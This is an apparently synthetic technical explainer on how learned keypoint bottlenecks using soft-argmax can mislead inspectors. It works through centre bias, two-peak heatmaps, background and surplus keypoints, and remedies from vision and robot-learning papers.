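# How learned keypoint bottlenecks mislead: background points, collapsed points and hidden appearance information

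## How a keypoint bottleneck works and what its readers assume

A keypoint is a position (x, y) in an image that a neural network outputs. In many vision systems, people label by hand where each keypoint should lie, for example on the corner of an eye. For *learned* keypoints, the network learns the positions during training without such labels. A keypoint bottleneck is a layer that passes only a small set of these positions to the rest of the network. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 numbers, and a bottleneck with 32 keypoints reduces it to 64.

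Computer vision researchers use keypoint bottlenecks to find the parts of faces and bodies without annotation. Robotics researchers place them between a robot's camera and its policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions. In both fields, the layer also lets a person (called an inspector below) draw the keypoints as dots on the image and see what the network apparently attends to. A list of several hundred abstract feature values can't be inspected this way. However, the drawing can mislead because of details in how the layer works and how it is trained.

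### From an image to a list of positions

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and produces grids of numbers, in which a high number means that a filter responded strongly at that place. A keypoint bottleneck needs K such grids, called heatmaps, one for each keypoint. *Unsupervised Learning of Object Landmarks through Conditional Image Generation* (Jakab, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives a good reference description of the rest of the layer.

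Let $S_u(\mathbf{x};k)$ be the score that heatmap k gives to grid position u for the image x. The layer first applies a softmax: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the whole grid Ω, so that the heatmap becomes a probability distribution $p_k$. It then computes the average position under that distribution, weighting each grid position by its probability:

$$p_k(u) = \frac{\exp S_u(\mathbf{x};k)}{\sum_{v \in \Omega} \exp S_v(\mathbf{x};k)}, \qquad u_k^*(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{u \in \Omega} p_k(u)\, u$$

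This operation is called soft-argmax, and robotics papers call the layer "spatial softmax". For example, suppose the cells at positions 1 to 5 in a single row have scores of 0, 1, 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives the third cell about 82% of the probability and the fourth about 11%, so the average position is 3.07, just to the right of the peak.

Averaging the cell positions, weighted by score, lets gradient descent train the filters that produced the heatmap. Gradient descent adjusts a network by following small changes in its error, and a small change in any score shifts the average slightly. Picking the highest-scoring cell would be simpler, but a small change in the scores usually leaves the same cell highest, so gradient descent would get no signal.

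Where the next network is an image generator, one more step follows. The layer discards the heatmap and draws a Gaussian blob at the computed position:

$$\Phi_u(\mathbf{x};k) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert u - u_k^*(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2\right)$$

The width σ is fixed (0.1 in the experiments of Jakab and colleagues), so every blob has the same size and strength whatever the original heatmap looked like. The re-rendered heatmap holds the same information as the two coordinates, which can be read off from the blob's centre, but its grid form suits a convolutional generator. The grids in these experiments are 16 by 16 cells. For speed, the implementation departs slightly from the formula. It sums the scores along rows and along columns and applies the softmax to each of the two profiles, so the horizontal and vertical coordinates can in principle come from different parts of the heatmap.

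A policy takes plain numbers as input, and robotics networks usually stop at the coordinates.

### Training by rebuilding an image

Without labels, the pressure that moves keypoints to useful places has to come from some other task. Jakab and colleagues used image generation. Their method needs two images of the same object, a source x and a target x′. The pair can be two frames of one video, or two random rubber-sheet distortions of one photograph; for faces they used about 200,000 celebrity photographs in this way. The keypoint network Φ receives the target. The generator Ψ receives the source image together with the blobs from the target, and its job is to reproduce the target. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the expected error

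$$\min_{\Psi,\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}'}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}', \Psi(\mathbf{x}, \Phi(\mathbf{x}')))\big]$$

where the loss L compares the two pictures mainly through the activations they cause in a separate, pretrained network.

The design assumes that skin colour, hair and clothing are the same in both images, so the generator can copy them from the source. The generator can get the new arrangement of the parts only from the blobs, so the error falls when the blobs sit on places whose movement shows how to redraw the picture. The bottleneck is needed because an unrestricted Φ would pass on the entire target image and the generator would copy it. But the loss rewards whatever helps to redraw the target, and no term in it is specific to a face, an object or a task.

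An earlier variant from robotics uses a single image. In *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) trained a network to compress a camera image into keypoints and to rebuild a small greyscale version of the same image from the coordinates alone, through a single linear layer. A second term in the loss penalised points that changed velocity abruptly. They wanted the points to represent the "where" rather than the "what", and fed them to a reinforcement learning method that controlled the arm of a PR2 robot. One of their comparisons suggests that reconstruction quality is a poor way to judge such a layer. A more conventional autoencoder rebuilt the images better (a validation loss of 5.29 against 6.01), but the controllers trained on its features became unstable. Using the keypoints, after the researchers had pruned the unreliable ones, the robot pushed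 a toy block to within 0.9 cm of its goal on average.

### Training by predicting actions

The same research group had already put the layer inside a policy. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) built a network of about 92,000 parameters that turned camera images into motor torques for the PR2 robot twenty times a second. Three convolutional layers produced 32 heatmaps of 109 by 109 cells. Soft-argmax reduced these to 32 points, and two small fully connected layers combined the points with the robot's joint angles, the pose of its hand and their velocities. Simple controllers with access to the objects' true positions first learned each task, and the network then learned to match their torques using the camera images. To save robot time, the researchers pretrained the vision layers to estimate the target object's position.

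On that position task, they also measured an error of 1.30 cm with softmax and average position. The error rose to 2.59 cm when they replaced the averaging step with an ordinary fully connected layer, and to 4.75 cm when they replaced both steps. The data set was small, about 1,000 images, and the alternatives had many more parameters to fit, so the bottleneck probably helped partly by reducing overfitting. The team also drew the learned points on the camera images and judged that most of them lay on the target object and the robot, which was a second reason to use the layer.

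Keypoint bottlenecks that use a spatial softmax are common in current robot learning. A diffusion policy produces a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by features of the camera image. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method, took a standard image network, ResNet-18, replaced its final averaging of features with a spatial softmax, and trained the whole encoder together with the policy. Training minimizes the error in the predicted noise, so a keypoint's location matters only through its effect on that error. Hugging Face, which maintains the robot-learning library LeRobot, has published a diffusion policy configuration with the same encoder and 32 keypoints. *GAP* (Buoso, Protopapa and colleagues, 2026) describes another common arrangement, in which a large pretrained image network stays frozen and only a small adapter ending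 in a spatial softmax is trained on the demonstrations.

The layer is popular for good reasons besides the pictures. In *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the image network the same and varied only the step that summarises its output. Across three simulated manipulation tasks and three kinds of generative policy, spatial softmax averaged a 90.0% success rate with 64 numbers, compared with 81.1% for average pooling with 512 numbers and 70.7% for passing on all 4,608 feature values. The advantage did not extend to a precise tool-hanging task with low-resolution images, where every method mostly failed and spatial softmax had the lowest success rate, at 4.7%.

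In these experiments, the feature map that feeds the layer measures 3 by 3 cells for an image of 84 by 84 pixels, or one cell for every 28 pixels in each direction. The dots can still land anywhere on the image, because an average over nine cells can take any value between them. A precisely placed dot is therefore not evidence of a precise heatmap. The order of the points also carries information. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the points at random during training and use, keeping each (x, y) pair intact, average success dropped to 33.0%. The policy depended heavily on which heatmap each point came from, which identical dots on an image do not show.

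### How researchers score learned keypoints

Nobody specifies where a learned keypoint should lie, so researchers usually score keypoints by how well they predict landmarks that people have annotated. Jakab and colleagues froze their trained network and, using labelled photographs of faces, fitted a linear map from the keypoint coordinates to five annotated landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth). They then applied the map to new photographs and reported the error as a percentage of the distance between the eyes. On the face data set MAFL, the error was 3.19% with 10 keypoints, 2.58% with 30 and 2.54% with 50. A concurrent method by Zhang and colleagues had an error of 3.16% with 30. When Jakab and colleagues replaced the keypoints with an unrestricted vector of 10, 20 or 60 numbers, the error rose to between 20% and 29%, which is good evidence that the bottleneck makes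 the network encode geometry in a form that a linear map can decode.

The score measures whether the keypoints *together* contain the positions of the landmarks, and is a much weaker check on any single keypoint. The linear map predicts each landmark as a weighted sum of all the keypoint coordinates and can give a keypoint a weight near zero, so a keypoint on the wallpaper behind the face doesn't worsen the score. It might even improve the score, because a keypoint that never moves could supply a constant term. The map that Jakab and colleagues fitted had no such term, and when they added one to a model trained on video, the error fell from 3.94% to 3.63%. On videos of sign-language interpreters, they trained 50 keypoints and compared them with seven annotated joints. To show the raw points, they matched each joint with the learned keypoint that fitted it best, which left 43 keypoints unmatched.

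### Five assumptions

For policies, there are usually no annotated landmarks to regress the keypoints to, and people often inspect the keypoints by looking at them drawn on the camera image. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (2026) overlays spatial-softmax keypoints on images from three real robot tasks, with captions that begin "Visual Focus on". Anyone who takes such an image at face value makes five assumptions, and each known failure violates one of them.

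1. The dot lies where the network's evidence lies. Finn and colleagues describe the output of the layer as typically the point of maximal activation, while a comment in the code of LeRobot calls it the "center of mass" of the activations. For a heatmap with one sharp peak the two descriptions come to the same thing.

2. The dot lies on something relevant to the task. *The Temporal Trap* (2025) describes spatial softmax as an interpretable summary that lets the policy attend to meaningful cues such as object positions. Buoso and colleagues report that with more than 200 demonstrations the keypoints do stick to particular objects and become reliable "semantic trackers". Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, also call the layer's output compact and interpretable, but they add that nothing guarantees that it isolates what the task needs.

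3. Different dots mark different things. Levine and colleagues gave every point its own colour and kept the colour from frame to frame, a natural way to draw them if each follows a separate feature. The soft-argmax formula, though, handles every heatmap by itself and contains no term that would hold two points apart.

4. Nothing but position gets through. Jakab and colleagues claim as much for their bottleneck, which in their account restricts the information from the target image to spatial locations. If they are right, an inspector who has seen the dots has seen everything that the next network receives from that image, and colour, texture and identity have stayed behind.

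5. The policy relies on the dots shown. The comment in the LeRobot code describes them as keypoints "for the policy to focus on". In the network of Levine and colleagues the points do carry all the visual information that reaches the motor layers, but a policy can ignore an input, and this one also receives the state of the arm. Finn and colleagues came closer to a test when they trained controllers without vision: these moved a bag into a bowl in 1 of 10 attempts, against 10 of 10 with the keypoints. So the controller needed the keypoints as a group. The comparison leaves open which of them it needed.

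## Dots that mark an average and not a thing

The first assumption, that a dot marks a place where the network responded, is safe only when the heatmap has one sharp peak. Soft-argmax outputs an average position, and for any other heatmap shape that average can fall where the network did not respond at all.

### Heatmaps with two peaks

Yang and Yeh (2025), in *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection*, give the example of a one-row heatmap with equal peaks at positions 0 and 4. Soft-argmax returns their average, 2, where the heatmap has no peak. If the correct position is 2, the training error is zero. Every gradient has the error as a factor, so the gradients are also zero and training leaves the two peaks in place.

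Such heatmaps also occur in real training. Yang and Yeh plotted heatmaps from STAR, an established method for locating facial landmarks with soft-argmax, and found two peaks in some of them after five passes through the training images. They show only a few faces and give no count, so it is unclear how common this is. Their own method drops soft-argmax and directly raises the score of the annotated cell relative to the others. On one face data set, it took 20 passes to reach an error that STAR took 44 to reach. This remedy needs an annotated position, which a learned keypoint does not have.

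For learned keypoints, a likely cause of a second peak is a second object that looks like the first. Finn and colleagues name this as a drawback of their layer, which outputs exactly one point per heatmap even when several matching objects are in view. Sun, Ryou and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *Self-Supervised Keypoint Discovery in Behavioral Videos*. Their method, B-KinD, learns keypoints from animal videos by reconstructing what changed between two frames. In videos of two fruit flies, the flies look alike, so each heatmap has a peak on each fly, and a single average would put the dot somewhere between them. They therefore located the two peaks first and applied the softmax separately to the region around each.

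The movement of a dot between two objects is also misleading. If the peaks are equal and one object moves, the dot moves half as far. If the peaks are unequal, the dot lies closer to the stronger one. The stronger peak has 73% of their shared probability when the scores differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. A change in lighting could therefore move the dot from one object towards the other while both stay still. If a filter in a robot's network responds to both fingertips of the gripper, the dot sits in the gap between them, where the gripper holds things, and an inspector would naturally mistake it for a keypoint on the held object.

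### The pull towards the centre

A single peak can also give a displaced dot. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation*, trace the displacement to the softmax. Their networks learn to locate human joints from labelled photographs, but the layer works in the same way. The softmax gives some weight even to a cell with a score of zero, because e to the power of 0 is 1. One such weight is negligible, but hundreds of them spread evenly over the map pull the average towards the middle.

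The size of the pull follows from the soft-argmax formula. Take a map with N cells and centre column c, in which every score is 0 except for one cell in column p with score s. If every cell had a weight of 1, the columns multiplied by their weights would sum to Nc. The peak cell has a weight of $e^s$ instead of 1, which adds $(e^s-1)p$ to this sum and $e^s-1$ to the total weight. The dot therefore falls at column

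$$\hat{x} = \frac{N c + (e^{s}-1)\,p}{N + e^{s}-1}$$

This is a weighted average of the centre and the true column, and the balance between them depends on the score. On a map of 16 by 16 cells with columns numbered from 1 to 16, N is 256 and c is 8.5. Suppose the peak is in column 15. With s = 5, the peak cell has a weight of about 148 against 255 for all the others together, and the dot falls at column 10.9. With s = 10, the peak cell's weight is about 22,026 and the dot falls at column 14.9. The dot has moved four columns, or about 65 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, because the network's confidence changed while the object stayed in the same place.

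Motion blur, a shadow or a partly covering hand could all lower the score. An inspector who watches the video would see the dot drift towards the middle of the picture and back, and might conclude that the object had moved. (The coordinate now also depends on how the object looks, which opens a route for appearance leakage.)

The number of cells matters as much as the score. A lone cell with a score of 10 would hold 99% of the probability on the 16 by 16 map, but only 65% on the 109 by 109 maps of Levine and colleagues. On a 3 by 3 map like the one in Chen and colleagues' experiments, a score of 5 is enough for 95%. So the pull towards the centre is mainly a problem for large maps with modest scores.

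In pose estimation, training penalises a dot that is displaced from its label, and Gu and colleagues found that the network learns to compensate by producing extremely high scores on very few cells. In one example, after ten passes through the data, the heatmap for a clearly visible ankle had shrunk to one or two cells. A learned keypoint has no label. If a network that receives the coordinates can learn that 10.9 means "the object is in column 15", the displacement does not increase the loss, and training may leave the dot where it is.

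It is also possible to undo the pull by calculation. Gu and colleagues solve for the true position, which in the notation used here gives

$$p = \frac{C\hat{x} - Nc}{C - N}$$

where C is the total weight, the denominator of the softmax. In the example with s = 5, C is about 403, and the formula recovers column 15. Their full method combines this correction with an extra loss that shapes the heatmap early in training. With one standard network, it raised the average precision on the COCO photographs, the usual accuracy score there, from 68.2 to 71.2.

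The correction assumes that cells away from the joint score close to zero, which the softmax does not ensure. Adding 3 to every score does not move the dot, but it multiplies C by about 20, so the formula gives a wrong answer. Some networks, including that of Finn and colleagues, set negative scores to zero before the softmax, which at least gives the scores a floor. An inspector should check the background scores before applying the correction.

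Averaging is still sensible when the evidence is ambiguous, because the mean minimises the expected squared error. Gu and colleagues compared it with picking the highest cell. On people with more than half of their joints occluded, averaging had the smaller error, at 17.4 pixels against 19.0, while on people with little occlusion the highest cell was slightly better. A policy may well benefit from averaging in ambiguous cases, but someone inspecting the dots on the screen can't tell a best guess under uncertainty from a confident detection.

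### Absent and hidden objects

If the object leaves the image and every score falls to 0, the formula puts the dot at 8.5, the centre of the map. The same arithmetic places all keypoints near the centre early in training, when the heatmaps are still almost flat. In a real scene the scores are never exactly equal, so the dot will usually lie at the weighted average position of the leftover responses. In either case the layer must output two coordinates, just as it does for a visible object, with no third number to mark them as invalid.

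Finn and colleagues had this problem with their robot. When something blocked the view of an object, the scores dropped and the position of the peak became unpredictable. Some keypoints had never followed an object, because the autoencoder had used them to account for changes in lighting and camera exposure. The researchers summed the softmax probability in a 3 by 3 pixel window around each dot and counted the point as present if the sum was at least 0.95. They then smoothed each position with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving point from noisy measurements. The filter received a new measurement only when the point was present, and otherwise predicted the position from the earlier motion.

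They used the same test to discard points. They recorded fifty images of the goal scene over two seconds and removed every keypoint that was not present throughout. When the task was to scoop up a bag of rice, this left three of the sixteen keypoints. As a check, they ranked all sixteen by how well each helped predict the next state of the scene, and the three they had kept ranked first, second and fourth. In the block-pushing task, the controller became unstable without this pruning.

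Finn and colleagues report that their learned points usually had almost all of their probability at the dot, which partly supports the first assumption. But there were enough exceptions to make a controller fail, and a picture of all sixteen dots would not have shown which points they were. The filter also makes the dots harder for an inspector to interpret, because during an occlusion the filtered dot is a prediction and not a measurement.

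B-KinD offers similar evidence from a different kind of training. Sun and colleagues use the highest value in a heatmap as a confidence score. Keypoints on mouse body parts had compact heatmaps with a high peak, while keypoints on the background had heatmaps with a low peak that spread over the image. The score also fell when a body part was hard to see. For the nose of a white mouse, it was 0.5 to 0.6 in two frames where the nose was visible and 0.3 to 0.4 in two where it was harder to see. These are illustrations, and the researchers do not report how often a confidence threshold would misclassify a keypoint.

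They also trained classifiers to recognise attacks, mounting and investigation between two mice. Adding the confidence scores to the positions raised mean average precision from 0.814 to 0.857. The largest gain was for attacks (0.654 to 0.763), when the mice move fast and hide each other from view. The heatmaps evidently held useful information that was missing from the positions.

Sun and colleagues also hid the low-confidence keypoints in their main figure of example results, and they say so. This makes the figure clearer, but most of their experiments used all the keypoints, so readers see a better set than the classifiers received.

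### What to plot besides the dot

An inspector with access to the heatmaps can detect all of these cases. The most direct way is to overlay each heatmap on the image, but with 32 keypoints that means 32 overlays for every frame. A few numbers per keypoint are more practical: the highest probability, the spread, the number of separate peaks, and the probability near the dot that Finn and colleagues used. For the spread, Sun and colleagues compute the variance of the heatmap around the dot,

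$$\sigma_x^2 = \sum_{u} p(u)\,(x_u - \hat{x})^2$$

where $p(u)$ is the probability of cell u and $x_u$ is its column. The same sum over rows gives the vertical spread, and together with the covariance the two define an ellipse that the inspector can draw around the dot. The table applies these measures to the 16 by 16 example, with the spread given as a standard deviation.

| Heatmap | Dot (column) | Highest probability | Spread (columns) | Number of peaks | Probability in the 3 by 3 cells around the dot |
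|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in column 15, score 10 | 14.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Peak in column 15, score 5 | 10.9 | 0.37 | 4.8 | 1 | 0.02 |
| All scores equal | 8.5 | 0.004 | 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Peaks in columns 3 and 15 of one row, both with score 10 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The last two dots are half a column apart, although one heatmap is empty and the other contains two strong responses. The highest probability separates these two cases but is not enough by itself, because it is higher for the heatmap with two peaks than for the one with a single weak peak. The probability near the dot is low in all three faulty cases, which makes it the best single warning, but the other measures are needed to find out what went wrong. The probability near the dot also fails as a test on very coarse maps. On a map of 3 by 3 cells, a 3 by 3 window around the middle cell covers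 the whole map, so a dot there would always pass.

### Sharper heatmaps and what they cost

Multiplying every score by a factor β before taking the exponential makes the softmax sharper, but this only reduces the pull towards the centre. In the worked example, β = 2 turns a score of 5 into 10 and moves the dot from column 10.9 to 14.9. Two equal peaks remain equal however large β becomes, so the dot stays between them. When the object is absent, a sharper softmax magnifies small differences among the leftover responses, so the dot may land right on something irrelevant.

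Sharpening also weakens the training signal. The effect of a cell's score on the position of the dot is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial s_u} = \beta\, p(u)\,(x_u - \hat{x})$$

so a cell with almost no probability has almost no influence. For a cell in column 3 of the example, the influence at β = 2 is about one eighteenth of what it was at β = 1. If the heatmap has settled on the wrong object, training can therefore do little to raise the score of the right one. Gu and colleagues describe such a case, in which the heatmap peaks at the left ankle when the label marks the right one. The wrong peak has to shrink to the level of its surroundings before the rest of the map receives a useful signal. Their soft-argmax networks took around sixty passes through the data to reach 80% of their final accuracy, compared with ten for networks trained to reproduce a labelled heatmap, and they attribute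 the delay to these gradients.

The alternative is to leave the softmax alone and penalise spread during training. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Object Landmarks as Structural Representations*, add a concentration penalty for each heatmap:

$$L_{\text{conc}} = 2\pi e\,\big(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2\big)^2$$

The layer used by Zhang and colleagues differs somewhat from soft-argmax. It applies the softmax across the heatmaps at each pixel, including one heatmap for the background, and then takes the weighted mean position in each heatmap. The variance penalty can be used on any heatmap that has a variance. Unlike a larger β, it discourages two distant peaks as well as a diffuse response, because both have a large variance. But it can cause the same loss of gradient as a larger β. Zhang and colleagues note that no gradient passes through the coordinates once all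 the weight lies in a single pixel.

Too much concentration can also reduce accuracy. Gu and colleagues tried the opposite penalty, which discourages isolated spikes. On the easier photographs, it lowered the share of probability close to the joint from 65% to 52%, and average precision over the whole data set rose from 67.1 to 69.2. Their networks had labels to keep the heatmaps in the right place, so the result may not carry over to keypoints learned without labels.

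The concentration penalty may also make background keypoints harder for an inspector to detect. It applies to every training image, including those in which the object is hidden, so it pushes the network towards a compact peak even when there is nothing to find. In B-KinD, low, spread-out heatmaps revealed the background keypoints. A network trained with a strong penalty might produce background keypoints with sharp heatmaps, which would pass every test in the table.

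## Background points in keypoints learned from images and video

The second assumption is that the dots lie on something relevant to the task. A sharp heatmap shows only that the network responded strongly at the dot, which may be on a curtain. For networks that learn from images and video without actions, "relevant" means part of the pictures' main subject, such as a face, a person or the characters in a game. A network can often reduce its training loss by placing keypoints elsewhere.

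### Reconstruction counts every pixel

A reconstruction loss sums errors over the whole image, so a badly drawn wall raises it just as a badly drawn cheek does. If a keypoint on the wall helps the generator redraw the wall, training can lower the loss by putting one there.

Jakab and colleagues dealt with a simple case of this problem. Their random distortions push parts of a photograph out of the frame and leave empty areas at the edges. To keep the network from modelling these areas, they excluded them from the loss, along with the outer 10 pixels of the original photograph, and phased the loss in over the next 20 pixels, in images only 128 pixels wide. This works for irrelevant patterns that researchers can foresee, but the wallpaper behind a face remains in the loss. Because the distortion bends the wallpaper too, a keypoint on it gives the generator information about how the wallpaper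 was bent.

The pressure to place keypoints on the background also depends on what else the generator receives. In the method of Jakab and colleagues, the generator also receives the source image, so it can copy a wall that has not changed. In a method that Lorenz and colleagues published in 2019, the generator receives only one blob and one short list of appearance values for each keypoint, and it has to produce the whole picture from these, including the wall.

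Dundar, Shih and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Pose, Appearance and Background from Images and Videos*. They trained their own approximate version of the Lorenz method on Human3.6M, a collection of fixed-camera videos of actors doing everyday activities. The data set includes masks marking which pixels belong to the person. For each keypoint, they calculated the share of its heatmap's probability that fell inside the mask, averaged over the images. The worst keypoint had 0.05% of its probability on the person when the model used 16 keypoints, 0.4% with 12 and 0.3% with 8.

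These shares are too low to be explained by vagueness alone. A completely flat heatmap would have a share equal to the fraction of the picture that the person covers, perhaps 10%. A keypoint with a share of 0.05% responds almost entirely to the scenery, so it is in effect a background detector.

Their remedy is to give the background its own route. A separate network, which never sees the keypoints directly, receives another frame of the same video with the person masked out and produces a clean background. The keypoints and their appearance values serve only to draw the person. A third network turns the keypoints into a mask M with values between 0 and 1, which blends the two pictures:

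$$\tilde{x} = M \odot \tilde{x}^{\text{person}} + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{x}^{\text{background}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Nobody labels the person during training. The background network and the keypoints come to represent different parts of the image because the background network is deliberately simple. It can easily copy pixels that stay in place but cannot easily reproduce a moving arm, so the keypoints represent the arm instead.

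With this change, the worst keypoint had 8.2% of its probability on the person in the 16-keypoint model, 4.8% with 12 keypoints and 2.5% with 8. More than 90% of its response still lay on the background in each model, and Dundar and colleagues say the problem remains. The keypoints improved as a set, however. On the sign-language videos, where a constantly changing display fills part of the background, a linear map from the keypoints placed 78.8% of the joints within 6 pixels of their annotated positions, up from 73.4%. On the face photographs of MAFL, the error fell from 4.34% to 2.76% of the distance between the eyes.

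The result for faces is surprising because the training images came from warping single photographs, which moves the background as much as the face and should have made the background network's task hard. The network learned to straighten the warped backgrounds, which Dundar and colleagues describe as overfitting that happens to help. In general, though, the method separates what stays still from what moves, so it would treat a swinging door as foreground.

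### Equivariance costs nothing on a still background

An equivariance loss, which penalises a keypoint that fails to move with the image content, might seem to rule out arbitrary positions. Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$L_{\text{eqv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert g(x'_k, y'_k) - (x_k, y_k) \rVert^2$$

where $(x_k, y_k)$ is keypoint k in one image, $(x'_k, y'_k)$ is the same keypoint in a second image, and g maps each position in the second image to the matching position in the first. For photographs, the researchers create the second image with a random warp, so they know g exactly. The loss is too useful to drop: without it, their error on faces rose from 3.15% to 8.42%. But it is indifferent to the kind of content. A keypoint that follows a pattern on the wallpaper through the warp satisfies the loss as well as one that follows an eye.

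For the Human3.6M videos, Zhang and colleagues also used real movement as g. They estimated it as optical flow, the displacement of every pixel from one frame to another, over ten frames. They report that this can push keypoints into the background. With a fixed camera, g leaves every still pixel where it is, so a keypoint that stays on a still region has a loss of zero. If a wrist moves 12 pixels and its keypoint moves only 10, the loss for that keypoint is 4, and errors in the estimated flow can add to it. Moving the keypoint off the body is an easy way to avoid this loss. Zhang and colleagues had removed the background from these videos before training, so the keypoints had probably drifted onto blank parts of the frame.

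Their remedy is a further loss term that rewards keypoints on moving regions:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = -\frac{\sum_{u} O(u) \sum_{k} \tilde{R}_k(u)}{\sum_{u} O(u)}$$

Here O(u) is the squared speed of the flow at pixel u, and $\tilde{R}_k$ is a Gaussian blob drawn at keypoint k. A blob lowers the loss only if it covers a moving region, such as an arm. Adding optical flow and this term together reduced the error on Human3.6M from 4.91% to 4.14% of the image width. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for optical flow without the term, so the term's own effect on the error is unknown.

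Because O is the square of the speed, a region that moves twice as fast counts four times as much. This is harmless when the person is the only thing in the picture that can move, but in an ordinary room the term would attract keypoints to a fan or a television.

### Training that favours whatever moves

Gopalakrishnan, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Unsupervised Object Keypoint Learning using Local Spatial Predictability*, tested the effect of such a preference for motion when the motion is irrelevant. They examined Transporter, which Kulkarni and colleagues published in 2019 and tried on Atari video games. Transporter trains on pairs of game frames by reconstructing one from the other, so its keypoints help most where the two frames differ.

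The test added a coloured strip to the frames of several games. The strip was horizontal, vertical or both, and its position changed randomly from frame to frame. Nothing in the game depended on it. Transporter placed many of its keypoints on the strip and missed parts of the game that stood still, such as the ladders that the player has to climb in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The evidence is a set of example frames, without a count of the keypoints on the strip.

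A moving camera causes the same problem without any artificial strip. In *Battlezone*, the player looks out from a tank, and the whole view shifts when the tank turns. The Transporter keypoints missed important parts of both the player's tank and the enemy's. In the driving game *Enduro*, they missed the road and the traffic. In *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Frostbite*, where the moving objects are mostly the important ones, they looked about as good as the keypoints from PermaKey, the researchers' own method.

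### Local predictability in place of motion

PermaKey looks for objects in a single frame, by asking how well each small region can be guessed from its surroundings. It has three parts, which train side by side:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild game frames. Its early layers supply a grid A of features for each frame.

2. A prediction network f estimates the features at each position (i, j) from the eight neighbouring patches, written ne(i, j). Training minimises its average squared error over N frames and all H × W positions:

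$$L = \frac{1}{NHW} \sum_{\text{frames}} \sum_{i,j} \big( f(A[\text{ne}(i,j)]) - A[i,j] \big)^2$$

3. A keypoint bottleneck like that of Jakab and colleagues receives the map of these errors and has to rebuild it from a few blobs.

The error is small for a patch in the middle of a blue sea, which is easy to predict from its neighbours, and large for one at the edge of an ice floe, which is not. The reconstruction loss in the last step still counts every pixel, but it compares error maps, in which the predictable parts of the scene are almost empty, so placing a keypoint there does little to reduce the loss.

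The jumping strip did not show up in the error maps, and PermaKey's keypoints stayed on the player, the ladders and other objects. The researchers' explanation is that the strip occurred throughout the data, so the prediction network had learned what it looks like. The protection therefore covers only distractors that are common in the training data. A strip that first appeared after training would probably produce large errors and attract keypoints.

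Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then trained agents to play the games from the keypoints, with 100,000 interactions each. An agent received the image features in a window around each keypoint, so a keypoint on the strip wasted one of these windows. The table gives the mean score over three trained agents for each method, with the standard deviation in brackets. All of these agents used the same kind of convolutional network to process the keypoints.

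| Game | Strip added | Transporter | PermaKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | no | 455 (161) | 520 (160) |
| *Seaquest* | yes | 357 (99) | 562 (115) |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | no | 983 (806) | 1,039 (417) |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | yes | 470 (213) | 575 (290) |
| *Frostbite* | no | 264 (15) | 311 (150) |
| *Battlezone* | no | no better than random | 10,267 (3,272) |

The difference is clearest on *Battlezone*, where it fits the example frames. The scores with the strip are weaker evidence. On *Seaquest*, Transporter lost about a fifth of its score and PermaKey lost nothing, but with three agents and such large deviations, the drop could be chance. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, both methods lost around half. The researchers suspect that the strip covered the fruit that earns points, which would lower any agent's score regardless of where its keypoints lie.

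The baseline is also open to question, because Kulkarni and colleagues had not released their code and the Transporter scores in the table come from a re-implementation. The original Transporter paper reports 388 on *Frostbite*, which is higher than PermaKey's 311, but only 237 on *Seaquest*. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with one that compares the keypoints in pairs, PermaKey kept its lead on all four games, but both methods scored lower on *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Seaquest*.

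PermaKey can also place keypoints on the background, as its paper acknowledges. The method looks for image regions that are hard to predict from their surroundings and has no information about the task, so it might settle on an irrelevant object. On *Frostbite*, for instance, some of its keypoints lie on the scoreboard. Image noise such as random black and white pixels could also attract keypoints, because no network can predict it from the neighbouring pixels. The paper calls this effect unclear, since the autoencoder may filter out the noise before the prediction step, and does not test it. One proposal is to accept surplus keypoints and let each task select the ones it needs. Anyone inspecting the keypoints would then have to check which ones the task selects as well as where they lie.

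### More keypoints than the object needs

A bottleneck with K heatmaps outputs K positions, even if fewer would be enough to describe the object. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained PermaKey on *Frostbite* with 15, 20 and 25 keypoints. With 15, the keypoints covered the most conspicuous things, such as the ice floes, the player and the scoreboard. The larger sets also covered the remaining objects, and the leftover keypoints fell on the right-hand border of the picture. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, agents with 5, 7 and 10 PermaKey keypoints scored 1,004, 1,039 and 1,003, so the extra keypoints didn't clearly help.

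Reducing K does not fully prevent background points. In the baseline of Dundar and colleagues, the worst keypoint was almost entirely on the background even with 8 keypoints, when there can hardly have been any to spare. In their improved version, the worst keypoint was further from the person with 8 keypoints than with 16. Using too few keypoints also leaves out parts of the object.

Another approach is to let the detector turn off individual keypoints. *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (Haque, Kosinski and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector by Minderer and colleagues (2019) that outputs each keypoint's two coordinates and the mean intensity of its heatmap. A sparsity loss penalizes the sum of these intensities, so a keypoint that contributes little to the reconstruction ends up with a low intensity. The system, which detects falls in older people, treats a keypoint as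 missing if its intensity is 0.05 or less.

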